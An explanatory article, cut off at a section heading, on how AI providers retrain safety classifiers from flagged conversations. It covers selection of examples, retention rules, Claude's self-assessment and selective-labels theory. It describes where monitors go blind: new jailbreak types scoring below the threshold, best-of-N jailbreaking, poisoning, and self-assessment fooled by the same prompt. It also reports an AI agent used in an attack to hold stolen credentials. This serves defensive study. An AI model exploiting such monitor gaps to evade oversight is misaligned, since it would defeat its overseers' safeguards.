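# How flagged conversations are used to retrain AI safety classifiers

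## What the retraining loop is and why providers run one

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation for how likely it is to break a safety policy. AI providers run classifiers alongside the main model to catch requests for help with, say, weapons or fraud, and replies that would give that help. When a score passes a set threshold, the classifier flags the conversation, and the system blocks it, queues it for human review, or both. Reviewers read some of the flagged conversations and record whether each one broke the policy. These judgements, called labels, go into the training data for the classifier's next version, which then flags new conversations for review.

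A classifier that reads the prompt can stop a request before the main model answers it, and one that reads the reply can catch harmful text produced in response to an innocent-looking prompt. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes running both in real time on the chatbot Claude to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reading the prompt and reply together appears to work better. In tests reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a classifier that read the whole exchange more than halved successful jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get help a model should refuse. That classifier also needed 50% more computing power, so Anthropic moved to a cascade, in which a light classifier screens every exchange and passes only what it flags to a stronger one.

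An offline monitor examines conversations after they have happened. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, it can be slower and stronger than the live classifiers. Anthropic's safeguards report presents it as a way to find jailbreaks already in use.

A provider can respond to a flag on a live conversation without refusing the request. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes adding instructions mid-conversation to steer Claude's answer away from harm, and issuing warnings or account bans for repeated abuse.

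### One turn of the loop

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an early and unusually full description of such a loop. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, explained how they built the company's moderation classifier, in work that dates from 2022. The models have changed a great deal since, but the order of work has not had much reason to. One turn goes roughly like this:

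1. The classifier scores production traffic, the real conversations that users have with the deployed system.
2. It flags every conversation that scores above the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a flag in that field blocks the reply and also sets off an automated review, with human review when needed.
3. Staff select the conversations that people will read. They need not stop at flags: Markov and colleagues mixed random draws with high-scoring and borderline cases, which turned up harmful examples many times faster than random draws alone.
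4. Reviewers read the selection. OpenAI, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), described trained staff who also look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can pick up a worrying signal and still miss the intent.
5. Reviewers label each conversation as breaking the policy or not, usually with a category such as self-harm or hate.
6. Engineers retrain the classifier on old and new labels together, sometimes adding machine-written variations on the real examples (synthetic variants).
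7. They test the new version on labelled conversations that they kept out of training. Markov's team also had colleagues attack each new version by hand, looking for weaknesses beyond the test set.
8. They release it, and its scores determine the next flags.

The first round of the loop is difficult because no classifier exists yet to find examples and reviewers have nothing to practise on. To start on the self-harm category, Markov and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 write texts from templates that varied the narrator, the type of text and the writing level.

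A round of retraining can also begin with a change of policy, as described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and a flag sent the user to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then developed new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research requests. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic did not report a matching figure for harmful requests that the new version lets through. It also did not say whether any of the new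 training data came from users' conversations, so the example shows how a classifier is retrained, tested and released more clearly than it shows how flagged conversations are used.

### The basic measures

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Attackers use a familiar technique, type A, in 900 of the harmful ones and a new technique, type B, in the other 100. Its classifier catches 90% of type A and 5% of type B, and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless conversations.

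| | Conversations a day | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, type A | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Harmful, type B | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 1,998 | 997,002 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,813 | 997,187 |

Prevalence is the share of conversations that are harmful, either across all conversations or within a reviewer's queue. Across this service's traffic, it is 0.1%. In practice, single categories can be even rarer. Among prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats.

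The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags, here 1,998 out of 999,000, or 0.2%. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, here 815 out of 1,000, or 81.5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 815 out of 2,813, or 29%. If every flag goes to a reviewer, the prevalence of harmful conversations in the review queue is also 29%.

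Only 29% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier wrongly flags just 0.2% of harmless conversations. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so this small error rate produces more than twice as many false flags as true ones. Accuracy, the share of conversations that the classifier gets right, is close to useless in these conditions. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.78% for the classifier in the example.

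Overall recall can also mislead. The 81.5% is an average of two very different figures, and it is this high only because type B is still uncommon. The provider also can't calculate it from the review queue. Reviewers can count the 815 harmful conversations among the flags, but the 185 that the classifier missed are scattered among nearly a million others.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and raising it reduces both. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a false flag. In Anthropic's cascade, a false flag at the first stage only triggers a check by the stronger classifier, so the first-stage threshold can be low. With Fable 5, users noticed every false flag, but Anthropic accepted many of them at launch because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

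*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The invented service flags 0.28% of its conversations. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a refusal rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals and depends on how much the policy forbids.

### Why public and invented data fall short

Markov and colleagues tried training on public datasets and on examples made up by people or models, either of which would let a provider avoid reading users' conversations. They found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic. The public texts often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. The production examples were usually much longer and contained few-shot prompts, in which the user shows the model several worked examples before making a request.

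The classifier learned some misleading patterns from this mismatch. In one round of testing, it gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets from academic datasets. An earlier model could mark the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. Of the 21 training examples containing that phrase, 17 were hateful.

Public datasets are also labelled under someone else's definitions. Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective API, an established tool for scoring toxic comments. Their classifier did better on the test set labelled under OpenAI's policy, while Perspective did better on most categories in a set of toxic comments from Jigsaw, the group behind Perspective. Labels are less useful to a provider when the policy behind them differs from the one it wants to enforce.

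The team then measured how much training on real traffic helps. They trained one model on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production examples. They tested all three on production traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all levels of recall. A perfect score is 1.

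| Category | Public data | With synthetic data added | With production data added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Production data improved results more in every row, even though less of it was added. The self-harm result is the most striking, but it is also the least fair comparison. The team describes using 69,000 curated synthetic examples to correct false alarms about hate, pairing insults with either demographic groups or objects such as a "black blanket". There is little reason to expect such examples to improve self-harm detection much.

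Markov and colleagues also recovered part of the gap with unlabelled production text, by training the classifier to represent public and production text in similar ways. When the only labelled data was public, this method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. When labelled production examples were included, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632. Most of the value seems to have come from having people judge real conversations.

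These numbers describe a small classifier from 2022. Language models now write much better synthetic examples, and Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on data it developed from written rules, so the gap may well have narrowed. No public figure shows by how much. Even with better synthetic data, nobody can write training examples for a type of attack that nobody has thought of. In the invented service, for example, type B first appears in the traffic.

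By GPT-5's release in 2025, OpenAI's chat models handled its standard set of forbidden requests almost perfectly, so OpenAI added a harder set of conversations meant to represent production data.

### What providers disclose

Anthropic's help page *How do you use personal data in model training* has the plainest statement that flagged conversations can become training data. Under the August 2026 version, which covers the consumer versions of Claude, if a safety system flags a conversation, Anthropic may use it for "training models for use by our Safeguards team", the group that works against misuse. The page lists this separately from the user's choice to let Anthropic train on chats, so Anthropic may use a flagged conversation this way without that permission.

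That permission doesn't show how often Anthropic uses it, but there is some evidence that it does. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one case that began with a flag. In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Staff reviewed the request, investigated further and found a platform that was giving researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. They banned the accounts involved. Anthropic says it fed findings from this and similar cases into its safeguards, but doesn't explain whether that meant new labels, new rules or something else.

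OpenAI is vaguer. Its 2026 statement on community safety commits it to strengthening its detection methods "in response to observed usage", which could equally mean retraining or new rules or blocklists. Not every company runs a retraining loop. According to a July 2025 version of Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, the company does not train the AI model or other systems on prompts and replies that go through its automated abuse review.

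None of these documents gives the number of flagged conversations that reviewers label, the share used in training, how often Anthropic retrains the classifier, or how much retraining improves it. Some of these omissions are deliberate, because Anthropic removed information that could help attackers from the public version of its 2025 safeguards report. The only figure on speed is that the company can often adjust its classifiers to close a newly found weakness within 1 to 10 days.

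### How the loop fails

The loop can go wrong in four main ways. First, harmful conversations that the classifier misses may never reach a reviewer, so the provider learns the correct labels only for conversations the classifier flagged, a problem called selective labels. For example, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes expert review of such material as happening only after a flag. Second, reviewers who face 2,813 flags a day, about seven in ten of them harmless, can fall behind or make mistakes, and their wrong labels then train the next version. Third, attackers can submit prompts or false reports to corrupt the training data, which is called poisoning. Fourth, traffic and attacks change over time, so a classifier that isn't retrained gets worse. If every attacker in the example switched from type A to type B, recall would fall from 81.5% to 5%.

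## Choosing which conversations to keep and label

A provider can label only the conversations it still has, so the choice of training examples depends first on privacy rules. These rules differ between consumers and businesses, and they often apply differently once a conversation is flagged.

### What providers may keep and reuse

When a consumer deletes a chat with Claude, Anthropic normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the scores from its safety systems for up to seven. The scores may help staff recognise repeat offenders after the text is gone, but they can't be used for retraining, because a classifier can't learn from a score without the text that was scored.

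Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that from September 2025 Anthropic would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, rather than asking them to opt in. Opting out still doesn't cover flagged chats.

Business customers have more protection than consumers. Anthropic deletes what they send through its API, the interface developers use to build on Claude, within 30 days unless an exception applies. Flagged conversations are an exception, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same limits of two and seven years for them. But Anthropic says it will not train its models on business conversations unless the customer opts in or reports the material, for example with a feedback button. Unlike the consumer rules, this policy makes no exception for flagged conversations. If "our models" includes safety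 classifiers, Anthropic can keep a flagged business conversation for two years but is not allowed to train on it.

Microsoft's rule is stricter still and bars training on traffic from its abuse review. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI masked anything in production traffic that might identify a person before they used it.

Anthropic promises to separate some chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using them to improve Claude. The promise covers chats that users have allowed it to train on and, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, conversations sent in as feedback. Anthropic makes no such promise for flagged chats. Staff need the link during an investigation to identify an account they might ban, but it isn't needed in a training example. Anthropic also says it uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, but gives no details.

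Masking can also remove evidence. A home address is incidental in a letter to a landlord but central to a message that exposes where someone lives. If the address is masked, a reviewer may not be able to tell the two messages apart.

### Traffic outside the loop

Some businesses have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts or replies after returning the reply. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the live classifiers still run on this traffic, and Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results. Under its *API and data retention*, Anthropic may also keep a flagged conversation from one of these customers for up to two years.

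The conversations that the classifier did not flag cannot be recovered, so nobody can sample them at random or search them for an attack that the company has since learned to recognise. The problem is milder for ordinary API traffic, but if staff discover a new technique 40 days after its first use, the earliest unflagged examples are already gone.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for conversations with its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and others of similar ability, so that it can detect attacks spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A monitor can detect this pattern only by comparing the requests. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small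 group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models on these terms. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta in November. As a stopgap, it let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention.

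With EFS, the customer stores its prompts and replies in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems run by Anthropic, or in some versions by the cloud provider, analyse a rolling window of that data. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team that contains no prompts or replies. Pogorelec (2026) explained in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations, which are not used to train models or classifiers.

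EFS flags conversations, and people judge whether the flags are right, but Anthropic can't use those conversations as training examples. The missing examples are unlikely to be typical. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes working with more than 100 businesses, including the largest US banks. A bank's security team has good reasons to ask about malware and stolen passwords, and a classifier that never trains on such requests may keep flagging them. Some of the missing examples will be harmful, because Anthropic has found attackers using credentials stolen from its enterprise customers.

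OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, a month before EFS. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described it as a way to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. According to The Stack, OpenAI's customers can also store the data on their own infrastructure.

The rules for Claude now look like this:

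| Traffic | Unflagged conversations | Flagged conversations | Use in training classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Kept until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Kept up to 2 years | Allowed if flagged |
| Business, standard API | Kept up to 30 days | Kept up to 2 years | Only if the customer opts in or reports them |
| Business, zero retention | Not stored | May be kept up to 2 years | Only if the customer opts in or reports them |
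| Business, EFS | Stored by the customer | Stored by the customer | Not allowed |

Another gap, unrelated to privacy, involved contractors whom Anthropic hires through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not cover this traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the gap, and Constantin (2026) set out the details in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Nothing from these exchanges reached a reviewer because an internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

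This time Anthropic could check because it still had the transcripts, which it wouldn't have had with zero retention. It ran a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same platforms, had produced 757 of those, and deliberate attack exercises accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Those 62 are a reassuringly small number, but the count depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous biology.

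### How OpenAI picked conversations to label

Even the traffic that a provider may use is far more than people can read. Markov and colleagues narrowed it down with active learning, which means letting the current model help choose the examples most worth labelling. They repeated three steps:

1. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest classifier.
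2. They selected items from that sample in three ways at once. One stream was purely random. A second drew at random from items that scored above a threshold in some category. A third took the items with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. They pooled the selected items and reweighted them to make the final set more varied.

The random stream keeps part of the training data similar to ordinary traffic. The high-score stream supplies most of the clearly harmful conversations, along with harmless ones that the classifier confidently got wrong. Such mistakes can be hard to make up as synthetic examples. When Anthropic tested a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it flagged some that staff later judged harmless, partly because of events in the Middle East, according to Anthropic. The cases in Anthropic's synthetic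 test data had been much clearer.

The uncertainty stream selects conversations the classifier is unsure about. If the classifier gives a conversation a score of 0.98 and a reviewer agrees that it is harmful, the new label changes the classifier little. At 0.5, the classifier has no firm prediction, so either label helps to settle where the boundary between harmful and harmless lies.

To reweight the data, the team grouped items by metadata they did not name and gave each group a weight proportional to the square root of its size. Suppose the groups are two apps built on the same model, one with 10,000 candidate conversations and the other with 100, and reviewers have time for 500. Sampling in proportion to size would give the small app about 5 of the 500 places. The square roots are 100 and 10, so the team's rule gives the small app about 45. The large app still supplies most of the examples,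 but the classifier gets a reasonable number from the small one.

Reweighting also makes the final set unrepresentative of the traffic, so a provider needs a separate audit sample to measure prevalence or recall. The team adjusted the mix of streams over time as traffic changed and as they decided which categories most needed work.

### Testing active learning against random choice

To find out how much this helped, the team ran the same training process twice, once with active learning and once with random selection. Each run started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the team trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 production samples, chose about 2,000 of them for labelling, and added those to the training set.

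About 40% of the actively chosen samples broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The gain varied by category:

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful content with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
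| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

At these rates, reviewers would have to read about 111,000 random samples to find 100 examples of self-harm, compared with about 5,400 samples chosen by active learning. After three rounds, the classifier trained on actively chosen samples had also improved more in every category than the one trained on random samples. The team put the improvement at up to tenfold for rare categories.

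Sexual content accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 40%, which makes the figure less impressive. That category includes ordinary erotica, which was already the most common kind of rule-breaking in the random sample. Self-harm still made up less than 2% of what reviewers read. The highest multiplier, for hateful threats, is also the least reliable. If the percentages cover all three rounds, or about 6,000 labels in each run, random selection found only about two hateful threats, and one more would have cut the multiplier by a third.

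After several rounds of active learning, the team still had very few real examples for some subcategories, so they asked a language model to write more in the same style and sent those for labelling.

The experiment also can't show how much each stream contributed, or whether the high-score stream would have done as well alone, because it compares the whole mixture with random selection. This matters for a provider that labels only flagged conversations, which is roughly the same as using the high-score stream alone. The team did not try diversity sampling, which picks examples unlike one another, because it needed too much computing power. They also started with a weak classifier trained on public data. A mature classifier might gain more from active learning because its scores are better, or less because it has already learned from the easy cases.

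The experiment's main limitation is that it measured how many harmful samples reviewers found, which is little evidence about the ones they missed. Only the random stream can select a harmful conversation that scores 0.02 for labeling. A threat in a language the classifier handled badly, for example, could easily have scored that low, since only about 5% of the team's training data was in languages other than English. The test set could have exposed such gaps only if it contained enough of these cases. It held about 5,500 production samples, and if the team drew them at random, only about five involved self-harm.

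In the invented service from the previous section, the new technique, type B, appears in 100 of every 1,000,000 conversations. If reviewers labelled 2,000 random conversations per round, they would find about one type B example every five rounds. A provider that wants to find it sooner needs leads that don't depend on the live classifier's scores.

### Leads from people and investigations

Some examples come from users who report mistaken flags. In OpenAI's Playground, a web tool for trying out its models, they can do this with a thumbs-down button next to the moderation warning. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that the company sets its moderation to catch too much rather than too little, so it should expect many of these reports. They are an easy way to collect harmless examples that the classifier got wrong. But they will underrepresent successful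 jailbreaks, because users have reason to complain when a harmless request is blocked and to keep quiet when a jailbreak works.

Feedback on the model's replies can help with the second kind of error. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. A user who receives a disturbing reply can thus alert the company to a missed case. But a reviewer still has to decide on the label, because a click alone doesn't show what was wrong and some people deliberately file false reports.

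Bug bounties pay outsiders who report a working jailbreak, which gives successful attackers a reason to come forward. A good report includes the full prompt and the harmful reply, and staff can check that the attack works before they label it. But bounty hunters look for whatever the programme pays for. If it rewards jailbreaks that extract weapons information, it will produce few examples of romance fraud.

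Threat intelligence, the investigation of organised attackers, starts from accounts and real-world events rather than single messages. Pogorelec described an operation from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Such cases are valuable because they come with strong evidence of intent, but they are hard to label because many of the individual requests may look like ordinary programming. If reviewers label every request harmful, they teach the classifier to flag ordinary programming. They might do better to label only the requests that are suspicious on their own, and to use the full sequence for a monitor that examines whole accounts.

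### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Offline monitors are another source of leads, but running a second large model over all traffic is expensive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., October 2026) described a cheaper method, which Anthropic had been using since that June.

After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model reuses the results it still holds in memory instead of reading the conversation again. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, the assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed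 to run the model. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't enter the rest of the conversation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier and would equal recall only if that classifier made no mistakes. Harmful conversations that both models missed don't lower the figure.

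A false positive rate of 1% is also high when nearly all traffic is harmless. In the invented service, it would produce 9,990 false flags a day. Even if self-assessment caught 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations, only about 7% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers couldn't read all the flagged conversations, so the priority scores matter a lot. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and alerts its safety team to accounts with several high-risk flags in one day.

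Self-assessment found more than 100,000 severe violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment led staff to a group that was using Claude's coding tool to automate scams in which fraudsters win victims' trust and then take their savings. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

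They also say self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. The most direct way to do that is to look for conversations that self-assessment gives high priority but the live classifier scored low. The classifier has probably missed something in these conversations, so they are far more useful to a reviewer than ones chosen at random. Reviewers still need to check them, because self-assessment has learned from a model's judgements too. Anthropic first trained Claude on example assessments by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning, partly rewarding it for priority scores close to that model's. A classifier trained on the assessments without human review could inherit Mythos Preview's mistakes.

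Self-assessment seems to depend less on past labels than an ordinary classifier does. In one test that 凤凰网 describes, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Detection of the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is encouraging for providers that have few labels for a type of harm. But Claude had learned what fraud is before this training, so the result may not carry over to a jailbreak that disguises the user's request.

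Detection also improves with the model's ability. Across four models of different sizes, it rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same false positive rate of 1%. The 96% is well above the 78% for Fable 5, so the two tests probably used different conversations.

Asking a model to judge a conversation it has just taken part in raises a more basic worry. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a prompt that persuades Claude to help may also persuade it that the conversation was fine. A separate classifier is often less capable, but the same prompt won't necessarily fool it.

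One of Anthropic's tests gives this concern some support. When the company used self-assessment to block attacks in real time, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes the weak result to feedback, since attackers could see what triggered a block and try again. That is a good reason to run self-assessment silently in the background, as Anthropic does. The feedback explanation doesn't rule out O'Shei's, because some of the successful prompts may have fooled Claude both times.

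Anthropic could find out by measuring detection separately for requests that Claude refused and for jailbreaks that worked. Refused requests are the easy cases, because Claude has already recognised the harm once. The 78% figure combines the two groups, so the rate could be much lower for successful jailbreaks, which are the most important conversations for training a classifier. Each assessment already records whether Claude refused, so the comparison would require no new data.

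## Why learning only from flags leaves the classifier blind, and how to correct it

Let X stand for a conversation and Y for the true answer about it: 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be 1 when the classifier's score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. A provider that reviews only flags learns Y when D is 1 and never learns it when D is 0. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, worked out what this does to the data in lending and bail, where the same thing happens. If π(X) is the probability that the system reveals the label of X, then labelled examples turn up in proportion to

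P(Y | X) × π(X) × P(X)

while the real traffic follows P(Y | X) × P(X). A fixed threshold makes π(X) equal to 1 above it and 0 below it, so the labelled data are the traffic with everything below the threshold cut off.

In the invented service, the cut looks like this, assuming that reviewers read every flag and never make a mistake:

| | All traffic | Flags only |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 1,000,000 | 2,813 |
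| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 815 |
| Share that is harmful | 0.1% | 29% |
| Type B as a share of harm | 10% | 0.6% |
| Measured recall of the current classifier | 81.5% | 100% |

The recall figure of 100% is guaranteed by how the test set was built. It contains only flagged conversations, so the classifier had already caught every harmful one in it. The precision figure of 29% is still sound, because precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful.

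Such a test set also favours the current version over any replacement. Suppose a new version catches 60 type B conversations a day instead of 5, but misses 10 type A conversations that the old one caught. Real recall rises from 81.5% to 86%, but recall on a test set of old flags drops from 100% to 98.8%. An engineer who trusted that test would reject the better classifier. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in criminal justice and other fields, where the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve on.

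Engineers can make the problem worse by labeling every unflagged conversation as harmless. They might do this because the classifier needs examples of ordinary traffic, and 99.98% of unflagged conversations are harmless. However, 95 of the day's type B conversations then enter the training data as harmless and 5 as harmful, so the classifier learns to classify type B as harmless.

Five labelled examples of type B a day add up to about 150 a month, which may be enough to learn from. But the classifier flagged those five because they scored high, perhaps because they looked like type A, so it may learn little from them about the other 95. A technique that the classifier never flags would produce no labelled examples.

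### What the theory says

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. Its main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so nobody can check a risk model against the people who stayed in jail. The paper's method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A lenient judge may release a defendant whom a strict judge would have detained, and the court can then record the outcome.

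This works only under the conditions set out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025). Courts must assign cases to judges more or less at random, the judges must differ in leniency, and nearly every kind of defendant must have some chance of release. Even then, calculating the exact error rate requires a further assumption that Chen and colleagues consider too strong for most uses. Without it, they can only give a range.

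A single threshold flags every conversation that scores above it and none that scores below it. To get labels for some lower-scoring conversations, a provider could apply a lower threshold to a random slice of traffic, for review only. Court decisions are hard to compare because a judge may react to something that isn't in the file, such as the defendant's behaviour. A flag depends only on a score, which the provider can store, so the provider knows exactly how the labelled conversations were selected, unless reviewers choose by instinct which flags to open.

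Collecting more flags narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the bias. Chen and colleagues show that as the data grow, the error rate measured on labelled cases converges to the true rate for those cases, which generally differs from the rate for all cases.

The usual correction for a lopsided sample is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each labelled case 1/π(X) times. If reviewers read one in ten conversations of some kind, each one they read counts as ten. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that this often fails with selective labels because the method requires every case to have some chance of being labelled. Below a fixed threshold that chance is zero, so there are no labelled cases to weight, and the model's predictions there are extrapolation.

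Their own solution was to trust experts on the kinds of cases they almost always dismiss, and to add those cases to the training data as negatives. They tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, but it clearly helped only in a partly artificial version of the data, in which they had set the outcomes so that every confident dismissal was correct. Assuming that such dismissals are correct may be reasonable for hotline staff with years of experience. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be to label low-scoring conversations harmless, which is the mistake that hides type B.

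Kilbertus and colleagues proved a more general result about retraining. If the current threshold never accepts a group of cases that the best possible rule would accept, then at least one of the models that look best on the labelled data is worse than the best rule in reality. This is because the labelled data contains no cases from the group, so a model can go on rejecting all of them without scoring any worse on that data. In the invented service, "accept" becomes "flag", and the group is any technique that always scores below the threshold. A retrained classifier may still generalise well enough to catch the technique, but training on the labelled data doesn't reward it for doing so.

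*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes a group as censored when a system never receives a label for anyone in it, however often the system retrains. Censoring isn't necessarily an error, since the group may really be negative. It does damage when the system wrongly presumes the group is negative and never checks.

In one of their simulations, a lender's starting data contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The lender then rejected the whole group in every later round. Chien and colleagues measured the damage with AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). They compared each faulty system with one that had started from representative data:

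| What went wrong | AUC on the data collected | True AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Group's successes missing from the starting data | 0.811 | 0.660 |
| One-time change in the approval rule | 0.790 | 0.638 |
| Group's features shifted after the starting data | 0.787 | 0.614 |
| Nothing (representative data) | 0.756–0.795 | 0.756 |

In each comparison, the censoring system looked slightly better than the healthy one but was much worse. The one-time change is the most worrying case for a provider because it is so ordinary. A company that raises its threshold for one busy week, to spare its reviewers, might lose a category of harm from its training data and not get it back after lowering the threshold. However, these simulations were small and the exclusion was total, and a category that still produces a few flags can recover.

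*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) proves that a single round of retraining on selected cases can leave a model as far from the right solution as its settings allow. The proof uses a toy example in which every case is positive. Nine in ten cases have the feature value −1 and the rest have +1. The model multiplies this value by one adjustable number, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum B. The system accepts a case and reveals its label when the product is at least 0.

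If the model could train on all cases, the best θ would be 0, which would put both kinds of case exactly on the threshold, and the system would accept both. But once someone deploys a θ above 0, the model gets labels only for the +1 cases. These are all positive, so a larger θ fits them better, and retraining raises θ to its maximum, B. The other nine-tenths of cases fall further below the threshold, even though the population has not changed.

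The example depends on a fixed threshold and on a model so simple that it can't raise one group's score without lowering the other's. Modern classifiers don't have this limitation. The result shows that retraining on flags is not always guaranteed to converge on the right answer, but it doesn't show how often retraining fails or how badly.

Valdrighi and colleagues also propose a remedy. Engineers state a range for the probability that each unlabelled case is positive, then train the model to minimize a worst-case loss based on those ranges. This limits how far the retrained model can be from the one that full labels would have produced, and the limit shrinks as the ranges narrow and more cases get labels. In simulated lending, the method came close to retraining with every label. Useful ranges are hard to find, however. A range of 0 to 1 is always correct but nearly useless, so a provider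 would need evidence from conversations below the flagging threshold to narrow it.

### Policing and card fraud

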